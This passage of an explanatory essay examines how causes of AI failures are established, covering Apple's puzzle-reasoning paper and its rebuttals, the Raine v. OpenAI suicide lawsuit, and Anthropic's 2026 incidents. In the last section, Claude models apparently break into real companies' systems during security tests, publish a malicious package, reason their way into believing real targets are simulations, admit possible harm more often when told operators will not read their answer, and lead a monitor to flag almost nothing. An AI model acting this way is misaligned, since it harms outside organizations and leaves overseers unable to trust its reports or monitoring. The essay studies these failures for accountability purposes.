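The reply had plenty of faults of its own. Its reference list gave Apple's paper the catalog number of a paper about DeepSeek R1. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, pointed out more errors, including a claim that Blocks World belongs to a very hard class of computing problems, which he called "flat-out incorrect". Lawsen later wrote that he had intended the reply as "obvious satire" (Kellogg, 2025, *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*), and The Decoder reported that he found its spread "kind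 of scary".

Marcus called the reply "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* and concluded that Apple's paper still looked "basically correct". But Apple's test was still flawed, even if the reply was a joke and contained errors, because six pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three.

### What fits in 64,000 tokens

Opus and Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and Apple had limited Claude and DeepSeek to 64,000 of them per attempt. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Apple required a list of moves in which each move gave three numbers: the disk, the peg it left and the peg it went to. At about 10 tokens a move, the lengths are:

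| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the full list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

So Claude and DeepSeek could not have given a complete answer for 13 disks or more, however well they reasoned. Even 12 disks left little room, because the limit covered the working as well as the answer, and Apple instructed the models in its prompt to write out every solution they considered in full. A model that drafted the 12-disk list once and copied it as its answer would have needed about 82,000 tokens.

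But the limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer takes up only 4% of the allowance. The first version of the reply hid this problem with a bad formula. It assumed that a model had to repeat the entire list after every move, at 5 tokens a move, so that the total was

5 × (2ⁿ − 1)²

For eight disks, the formula gives about 325,000 tokens, five times the 64,000-token limit. Yet DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles within the limit, which would have been impossible if the formula were right. The formula also doesn't support the ceiling of seven or eight disks that the reply gave for these models, since it allows only six within that limit.

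Lawsen issued a correction on June 16, under his name alone. In it he used a figure of 10 tokens per move, put the ceiling at 12 or 13 disks, and conceded that accuracy had collapsed well below that. Apple eventually dropped every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 disks.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Opus and Lawsen also changed the format of the answer. They asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and reported "very high accuracy". They did not give the number of attempts, and in a footnote they attributed the small sample to a limited budget.

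A correct program shows that a model can produce the method, so it counts against the idea that the models had no plan for solving the puzzle. It doesn't show that a model can follow the method for hundreds of moves. It also doesn't show whether the model worked out the method or memorized it, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common online. Shojaee and colleagues make this objection in their appendix. They compare using a program to a student asking for software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

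Chan thought this was the wrong standard. He wrote that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error either, and would write a program instead. That is a good reason not to equate reasoning with writing out every step without a mistake. But it doesn't make Apple's measurement false, and some jobs require an AI to carry out a long procedure correctly without being able to use a program.

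Chan also reran the Tower of Hanoi test and read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output. With nine or more disks, the model would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct method, and then write a wrong list of moves without working it out. This is a simple explanation for the drop in the amount of reasoning that had surprised Apple.

Apple argues in its appendix that the token limit doesn't explain the failures, because the mistakes came early. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 out of 1,023, which rules out running out of room partway through the list. But Claude would also be likely to make an early mistake if it was writing the list without working it out, so the timing doesn't show whether Chan's explanation or Apple's is right. The evidence is better for eight disks, because the first mistake came around move 40 or 50 and Chan did not report the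 same shortcut at that size.

### Which failures remained

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both of the main criticisms with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the model for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, restarting from the position it had reached, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. The results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, and the copies often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

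This is good evidence that output length was not the only problem, though Apple had not tested Gemini and there were only ten trials at each size. Shorter answers may also remove the advantage of memorization. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) raises the possibility that a model asked for the whole solution at once can recite a memorized sequence.

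In River Crossing, the team used only puzzles that had solutions, and Gemini solved some with 100 pairs. That sounds far harder than the puzzles Apple's models had failed, but these crossings used a boat for four, which allows a simple routine: two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and so on. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and never separates an actor from their agent. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. Gemini could therefore carry out a routine of nearly 200 steps, but had trouble with a much shorter puzzle that required a search. (The team had some funding from Google's charitable arm, which it disclosed, and its results were both good and bad for Google's model.)

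The criticism also doesn't explain the failures Apple reported with three pairs, since that puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. Chan found that models did much better on it when he called it by a familiar name, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of using actors and agents. This is some of the best support for Apple's broader suspicion, because a change of name should not affect a solver that works from the rules.

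The prompts make another of Apple's arguments look weaker. To show that the models couldn't follow instructions, Shojaee and colleagues gave them methods for two puzzles and found no real improvement. The method for the Tower of Hanoi was a proper recipe, but the one for Checker Jumping was to try possible moves and back up whenever they led nowhere. That search can take an enormous number of steps, and the method doesn't specify which move to make next. Failing to complete it by hand therefore doesn't show that a model can't follow a recipe.

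Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a real procedure for solving Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. The models got most moves right, but each failed repeatedly at a few positions. OpenAI's o4-mini often chose the right move but left out one red checker from a long row when it wrote the new position. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, but they did not test it. If it does help, part of the failure comes from how the puzzle is written down.

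Their results also show a gap in one of Apple's reruns. Apple ran DeepSeek R1 again with the randomness in its word choice turned off, found that accuracy still collapsed, and concluded that random slips in long answers were not the main cause. That conclusion is fair for random slips, but a model can also make the same copying mistake every time, and turning off the randomness would not remove such mistakes.

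### Collapse without a basic limit

A small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks, because each added disk makes the solution longer. If a model got each move right 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would solve five disks about 73% of the time (0.99³¹), seven disks 28%, eight disks 8%, and ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts.

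In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that a model assuming independent errors fit the data badly. They proposed instead that small errors in how a model picks out relevant text build up until they cross a threshold. Their formula predicts accuracy from the length of the task and two fitted numbers, which represent the noise per token and the number of plausible ways to go wrong. They tested it on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts. It usually fit well, but it failed completely in one case.

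Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models in the study, and "accumulated noise" is a more welcome diagnosis for an AI company than "collapse of reasoning". The two researchers disclosed the affiliation and published their data, so a skeptic can refit the curves. A perfect fit would weaken Apple's inference from failure on long puzzles to a basic barrier to reasoning, but it wouldn't refute everything in Apple's paper, which also describes the problem as a limit on exact computation.

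### How the scores aged

Apple's scores were soon out of date. In the 2025 paper, models already failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers on each side, which takes 24 moves. Using Pushkin and Abbé's method, which looks several moves ahead and takes votes when the answers differ, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of the puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.2 had instructions for solving the puzzle and a lot of outside help. Pushkin and Abbé also cite a system by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues that completed a million-step Tower of Hanoi without an error in late 2025 by using a separate model call for each move and voting on the answers.

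Models working alone still had trouble in spring 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), an April study of nine kinds of puzzle, describes a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), also from April, three leading models solved no puzzles on any of the benchmarks, each of which had 200 test puzzles. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 54% of a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles, 26% of a set of hard mazes, and all 50 Snowflake logic puzzles.

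The October results also avoid one of Apple's original mistakes because they separate wrong answers from missing ones. Opus 5.5 solved 27 of the 50 Sudoku puzzles, or 54%, and it reached its output limit in 14 of the 23 it failed. Excluding those 14, it solved 27 of 36, or 75%. Neither percentage is definitive. A model that runs out of room has still failed to solve the puzzle, but the separate count lets readers see how much of the failure to attribute to the limit.

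### What public testing can replace

The rules of River Crossing, the length of a Hanoi solution and the wording of the prompts were all public, and critics could pay to run most of the same models, so nobody had to settle whether Apple wanted to embarrass its rivals or Lawsen wanted to protect Anthropic. Mobileye's demonstration after the Uber crash also used a public recording, but outsiders couldn't run Mobileye's software on it. In Apple's case, people with opposite interests could expose each other's mistakes, and both sides changed their papers. In Apple's original abstract, still on its website, Shojaee and colleagues raise "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities". The later version omits "crucial" and "true".

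The corrections reached readers more slowly than the mistakes had. In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbé, whose paper lists Apple as an affiliation, still cited the joke reply as evidence that the models could write a program for the puzzle. They described the program as Python, but Lawsen had asked for Lua. The claim is probably true, since Chan says the same, but the original test reported no sample size.

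Even Apple's test was not completely open. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had to estimate its success rates from the graphs because the paper did not list them. Apple also filtered out answers that were not in the requested format, which might have included some that objected to an impossible puzzle. DeepSeek R1's score of 18.2% is a small sign that this filter may have affected the results. Apple reported using 25 samples, so every score should be a multiple of 4%. A score of 18.2% would fit four successes out of 22, if the filter had removed three answers, but only Apple's records could confirm that.

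Access to the models also varied. DeepSeek had released R1 for anyone to run, so Apple could run it on its own servers and control its randomness precisely, and a critic can repeat that test as long as copies exist. OpenAI did not show o3-mini's reasoning, so outsiders could not check whether it had tried to solve a long puzzle or taken a shortcut.

The bigger limit is that Apple made a general claim about how these models behave. If the claim is true, it should hold on new puzzles, so a critic doesn't need Apple's original runs. The customer whose database an AI agent deleted has a question about one particular run. Outsiders can help establish general causation by testing whether that kind of agent ever deletes the wrong records from a dummy database. To show that it did so in this case, and why, they need the logs and the same version of the model. The customer and the vendor could release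 the logs with invented records replacing the private ones, but the vendor would still have to keep the old model available for others to run.

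## Raine v. OpenAI: a family and a company dispute the cause of a death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices, and on August 26 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The case depends on one set of conversations that nobody can repeat, whereas critics of Apple's puzzle tests could generate as many new answers as they could pay for. The family and OpenAI both have the transcripts but draw opposite conclusions from them.

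### The two accounts

The Raines sued for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes them calling the death a "predictable result of deliberate design choices".

The family's lawyers list those choices in the *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, remembered personal details, wrote as if it had feelings, and flattered him. The lawyers argue that he came to depend on it instead of people. They quote a reply telling him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to his mother about his pain. They also say that OpenAI never ended these conversations, although ChatGPT refuses requests for the text of copyrighted books.

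OpenAI answered in court on November 25. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the full chat history showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

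OpenAI also blamed misuse. Its terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking these rules.

OpenAI's defenses are not entirely consistent, though defendants are allowed to offer inconsistent ones. If ChatGPT played no part in the death, misusing ChatGPT can't have caused it. Breaking the terms of use might affect who is responsible, but it doesn't explain what happened. This use is also hard to call unexpected, since OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who want to hurt themselves.

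Adam's earlier illness is relevant to the cause of his death, and the family's own complaint quotes him dating his suicidal thoughts to about age 11. But the illness doesn't rule out the family's account. A bad reply is most likely to harm someone already at risk, so the illness and ChatGPT's replies could both have contributed.

### What each side has to gain

OpenAI has a stake because a finding against it would help the plaintiffs in dozens of similar cases. The family's lawyers also have a stake in the causal explanation. Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the amended complaint changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

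*News Alert* (2025), a press sheet for that complaint, promised "bombshell evidence" that OpenAI had twice removed suicide prevention safeguards to increase engagement. Readers can easily check whether the rules became looser by comparing versions of OpenAI's own policy documents, which the lawyers relied on. The motive is much harder to establish. OpenAI might have wanted people to spend more time on ChatGPT, or it might have thought that a chatbot that abruptly refuses to talk leaves a suicidal person alone. Internal messages from the time would be better evidence of the motive than either side's description.

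Tech Justice Law Project campaigns against dangerous chatbots and also represents the family. Its press release on the day of filing, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), relayed the allegation that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" Adam. The group needs cases that show chatbots are dangerous, and OpenAI has the opposite interest.

The parents have their own reasons to want an answer, and money may not be the main one. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that they want this "to never happen again to anybody else". That wish is a good reason to believe they are sincere, but not that they are right about the cause of the death.

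In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment" until the facts emerged in court. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI had announced its own conclusion about the cause three months earlier.

### The litigation by December 2026

A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on December 1.

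Judge Ethan Schulman is handling these cases in San Francisco. One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would free the company from strict product liability and require the families to prove that the company was careless.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other state attorneys general filed separate suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states may therefore win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Their suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so a reader should treat them as one analysis that eight states have adopted, much as the later fingerprint examiners adopted the first examiner's match.

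Attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular company can win votes. But the Florida Attorney General's Office is careful to claim "personal knowledge" only of the defendants' public statements. It makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a party believes but has not confirmed firsthand.

### Can a chatbot contribute to a suicide?

The most useful evidence on general causation came from OpenAI. On the day the Raines sued, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), acknowledging that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a user who mentions suicide and correctly receives a hotline number, but after many more messages gets an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

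This is a statement against interest because it describes the fault the family alleges. It is strong evidence that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it doesn't show that the resulting replies make anyone more likely to die.

Ryan McBain of RAND and his colleagues tested three chatbots with 30 questions about suicide, graded by risk with clinicians' help. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions, but their responses to slightly less direct high-risk questions varied. The study is a fair test of how chatbots respond to single questions, but it can't detect a safeguard that works at first and fails later in a long conversation.

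Researchers at MIT and OpenAI came closer to measuring effects on people in a 2025 trial that followed 981 adults for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial wasn't designed to measure suicide, and it included no teenagers.

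The number of lawsuits doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI says more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, so at that rate about 81,000 users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have talked to it about how they felt. Lawyers could find 33 tragic conversations among these deaths whether or not chatbots are dangerous.

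The same arithmetic makes it hard to prove that chatbots are safe. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would contribute to about 800 more deaths a year, and few of those families would see the conversations. It might also save lives by persuading people to seek help. Even if it prevented more deaths than it contributed to, it could still have contributed to Adam's.

There is good evidence that a chatbot can give a suicidal person a dangerous reply, and there is a plausible way for such a reply to do harm. Nobody has measured how often these replies cause harm, and researchers can't ethically give them to people at risk to find out. But a company such as OpenAI could introduce a safety update to randomly chosen users first, then compare how often users with and without the update went on to contact a crisis line.

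### Did it contribute to this one?

The family's lawyers emphasize how the conversations escalated. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April. By March Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. The lawyers attribute the escalation to ChatGPT's design, but a teenager whose illness was getting worse for other reasons might also have written more, and more often about suicide. The escalation would be about as likely under either explanation, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them.

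The reply about Adam's mother is more informative, because it concerns something that might have protected him. To judge its effect, a reader would need to know what he had planned to tell her, what he did afterward, and whether ChatGPT gave him the opposite advice on other days. It may have done so, since OpenAI says that the referrals to help included "trusted individuals".

The causal question also has to be specific. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that a state case focuses on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while a federal case focuses on whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case for the state case. Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT might have contributed to one death but not the other.

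### Counting messages

Both sides rely on counts taken from the chat logs, and each count leaves out something important:

| Count | Cited by | What a reader would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 referrals to help | OpenAI | When they came, and what else ChatGPT wrote around them |
| 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, compared with 213 by Adam | The Raines | How many were warnings or hotline referrals |
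| 377 messages flagged for self-harm | The Raines | The total number of messages, and how often the software is wrong |
| 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions | The father of Mathias Habib, another teenager who died | How often these words appear in any chat about ancient philosophy |

Some messages may appear in both sides' totals. In the United States, ChatGPT refers people to 988, the national suicide and crisis hotline. OpenAI counts a reply that names the hotline as a referral, and the family could count the same reply as a mention of suicide. If each of 100 referrals used the word "suicide" once, they would make up about 8% of the 1,275 mentions. The other 92% could include both sympathetic and dangerous replies. ChatGPT also tends to write longer messages than its users do, which gives it more chances to use any word.

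A worse problem with OpenAI's number is that we should expect many referrals in the log whether the safeguards worked throughout or worked at first and then failed. In OpenAI's own example of how safeguards fail, ChatGPT refers the user to a hotline before it gives the dangerous answer. If, to use invented numbers, 95 of 100 referrals came before March and five came in the last six weeks, OpenAI's total of 100 and the family's claim that the safeguards had almost stopped working would both be true.

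The total is also smaller than it sounds because, according to the complaint, Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. If ChatGPT wrote half of them, 100 referrals would be less than a third of its replies on one such day.

Counting harmful replies would not be much better. If ten replies in 20,000 were harmful, the rate would be only 0.05%, but one of those ten would matter a great deal if it came on the last night. On the other hand, a long list of disturbing replies might include many that Adam ignored. A rate is useful for judging the product, but an investigator has to read the replies in sequence to judge its part in one death.

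Of the 377 flagged messages, OpenAI's moderation software scored 181 above 50% and 23 above 90%. In the complaint, the family cites OpenAI's claim that the software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, but also alleges that it gave the last image Adam uploaded a score of zero. If that's right, the software missed what may have been the clearest warning. OpenAI admitted in August that its software sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. If the family's lawyers ran the software on the messages after his death, the scores show only what OpenAI could have known at the time.

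### What the full logs can and can't show

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted "selective portions of his chats" without enough context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, keeping them private, but its own public filing also used selected facts from them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The family's choice counts slightly in their favor, since people who expected the full record to embarrass them would be less likely to open it. OpenAI's decision to seal the chats doesn't count much against it, because it had privacy reasons and did give them to the court.

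Courts may open more of these records. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered the release of chats in lawsuits over a mass shooting in British Columbia. But publishing someone's most private conversations does harm, and an independent reader with full access could check the parties' claims without making the conversations public.

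Full logs would show who first raised a subject, whether ChatGPT's replies became less safe over time, and whether Adam got around its safeguards or it stopped applying them. They would also show whether each quoted reply was typical.

The chat logs don't record what Adam said to people outside the chat or how those people responded. His messages about reaching out to others are evidence only of what he told ChatGPT, and he may have left things out. The logs also can't establish which replies he believed. They are an incomplete record of the software, too. OpenAI would have to supply GPT-4o's hidden instructions, the memories it had saved about Adam, the moderation records and the version of the model that was running.

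With all of that, an investigator could replay part of a conversation. They could give the old model everything up to Adam's last message, generate its next reply 200 times, and repeat the test with a safer model. This would measure how often each model gives a dangerous reply at that point. It would not show how the rest of the conversation would have gone, because a different reply would have changed what Adam wrote next. A replay of the Uber crash had less of this problem, because Herzberg's path across the road did not depend on how the software classified her.

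Hindsight can also distort a review of the chats, because anyone who knows how a conversation ended will find warning signs in it. A fairer review would mix Adam's chats with those of at-risk users who survived and gave permission, and remove the endings from all of them. Clinicians who didn't know which side had hired them would then mark the replies they considered dangerous. If they marked just as many in the survivors' chats, the dangerous replies to Adam could still have harmed him, but their number alone would be poor evidence that they did.

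### Was a safer design available?

The family's lawyers proposed age verification, parental controls, and automatically ending conversations about methods of self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. It also began sending some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

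These changes show what OpenAI could do five months after Adam's death, but they are much weaker evidence of what it could have done before. Parental controls were not new, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. But GPT-5, the reasoning model OpenAI mentioned, came out only in August. OpenAI had earlier reasoning models in April, but someone would have to test whether they handled such conversations better.

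US courts usually don't allow later repairs to be used as proof of fault, but California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. The argument over whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect what jurors hear about these changes, as well as what the families have to prove.

OpenAI's own measurements suggest ChatGPT had room for improvement. In August 2025, the company said that GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, which may leave almost three-quarters of them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%.

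OpenAI did not give the rate before this improvement, but a reader can work out a maximum. If the new rate is 1.5 times the old one, the old rate was at most 67%, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the old rate was at most 50%. By announcing the improvement, OpenAI in effect admitted that the earlier design had failed to give the intended safe response at least a third of the time in these tests. The tests were deliberately difficult simulations of high-risk conversations, so ordinary users would have met far fewer failures.

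A safer design also has to work for everyone else. Ending a conversation might keep dangerous information from a person, but it might also cut off the only conversation they were willing to have. The Raines' lawyers compare this with blocking copyrighted books, but recognizing a request for a book is much easier than judging how much danger someone is in. A less drastic option would have been to have a person review the 23 messages that scored above 90%, each of which gave OpenAI a chance to notice the danger. Before requiring such reviews, a court or regulator would want to know how many other users would trigger them by mistake. Mobileye left the equivalent figure out of its demonstration.

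The suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, bears on whether the later changes were enough. He died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI announced its planned improvements. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Like the Raines' first complaint, the family's account relies on one side's selection from the logs.

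### Europe's rules on missing evidence

The European Union has tried to make such cases easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet, which avoids much of the dispute in California. It also covers death and medically recognized psychological harm. A company could still argue that a chatbot's answers are information, which is not a product according to the directive's introductory text.

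The directive deals with evidence in several steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The company can ask for relevant evidence from the claimant too.
2. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
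3. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
4. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its causal role, especially because of technical complexity, it is enough to show that the disputed point is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

In a case like the Raines', a family could use the chat logs to show that its claim is plausible, then ask for OpenAI's tests of long conversations and its moderation records. The company could ask for medical records and other messages. This would make it harder for either side to present only the evidence that suits it.

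Under the directive, a court presumes a product is defective if the company withholds evidence, so the court doesn't have to decide whether the company was hiding a defect. The presumption applies even to a company that merely keeps poor records. The family would still have to deal with causation.

Industry groups such as DigitalEurope, which represents technology companies, objected that the presumptions nearly reverse the burden of proof. Almost any claim about AI is technically complex, so a rule for exceptional cases could become the norm. Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets. It would also be very hard for a company to prove that a teenager would have died even without its product.

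BEUC, which represents European consumer organizations, wanted the burden of proof reversed outright. Consumer groups argue that an injured person can't be expected to find a fault in software that only its maker can examine. They can also point out that the directive still requires a claimant to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and lets the company respond with its own evidence.

The consumer groups have the better argument about defects, since the maker holds the test results and can produce them. Their argument is weaker about what caused a suicide. OpenAI knows far more than the Raines about how GPT-4o worked, but it doesn't know what Adam would have done without it, and no disclosure could show that. If a court presumed causation in such a case, it would be deciding which side should lose when the cause is uncertain.

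## Anthropic's 2026 security incidents: a company revises its own diagnosis

A company that keeps an AI agent's full record can restart the agent from any point in it, whereas nobody can rerun the months before Adam Raine's death. Anthropic restarted its agents this way in the summer of 2026, after finding that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. Within six weeks, it had replaced its first explanation of the break-ins with a much less flattering one.

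In these tests, Claude had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's computer, an exercise called capture the flag. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a mistake in the test environment, which an outside firm called Irregular had built. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization's system, then stopped when it recognized that the target was a real company.

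### Three explanations in six weeks

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its makers don't want. Anthropic argued that the false instruction had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulations. It also pointed out that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

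A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "we do not believe these incidents represent operational issues alone". It now blamed "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". The first was motivated reasoning, meaning that the models "may have" interpreted evidence so as to keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

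On September 9 Anthropic dropped most of the hedging and named the two faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It also withdrew the main argument from July, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It still called the configuration error the "proximate cause".

The July post contained much of the evidence against its own headline, so a careful reader could have questioned the diagnosis that day. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 eventually recognized the target as real in all four of its runs, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way back to the idea that it was in a simulation.

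The wording also helped Anthropic distinguish its incidents from one at OpenAI, whose models had broken out of a sealed test environment. It appeared in a list of differences between the incidents, so Anthropic was explaining its own failure and comparing itself with a competitor in the same paragraph.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose, so by August 31 a misconfiguration could no longer explain every incident.

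### The wider search

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents in six runs. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting records for METR, an AI testing organization that was preparing an outside review. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

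Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that matched. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time.

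Having Claude review Claude also carried a risk. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic learned more from the search about how many incidents there were than about why they happened. It went back to the three original incidents to look for the cause.

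### Rereading the models' reasoning

In July, Anthropic treated what the models wrote as evidence of what they believed, which is a little like accepting an Uber operator's statement that a pedestrian appeared "like a flash". A model's written reasoning can leave things out or justify something the model would have done anyway.

To test this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information the model had received during the incident, separately. The copies judged 79% of these items to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. The research model did better. It had judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system while it was debating the question, compared with 66% for its copies.

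Part of the gap for Mythos 5 may be reasonable, although it looks damning. The copies saw each item without the earlier context, so they presumably didn't see the instruction that there was no internet. A person who trusted that instruction would also read the clues differently. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether each item was real, whereas nobody had asked Mythos 5. A fairer comparison would give the copies the false instruction but hide Mythos 5's earlier actions.

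Mythos 5's answers to later questions are harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to upload the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although it had by then seen much more evidence that the internet was real. It also admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% versus 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

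Anthropic also tried tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translation suggested that the surroundings were real. These translations can contain fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### What the replays tested

A replay doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own behavior. Anthropic cut off a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and had it continue from there many times. In longer replays, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses. An AI grader then judged whether the model had repeated the harmful action.

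| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real, just before it committed to its plan | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the test in about 45% either way |
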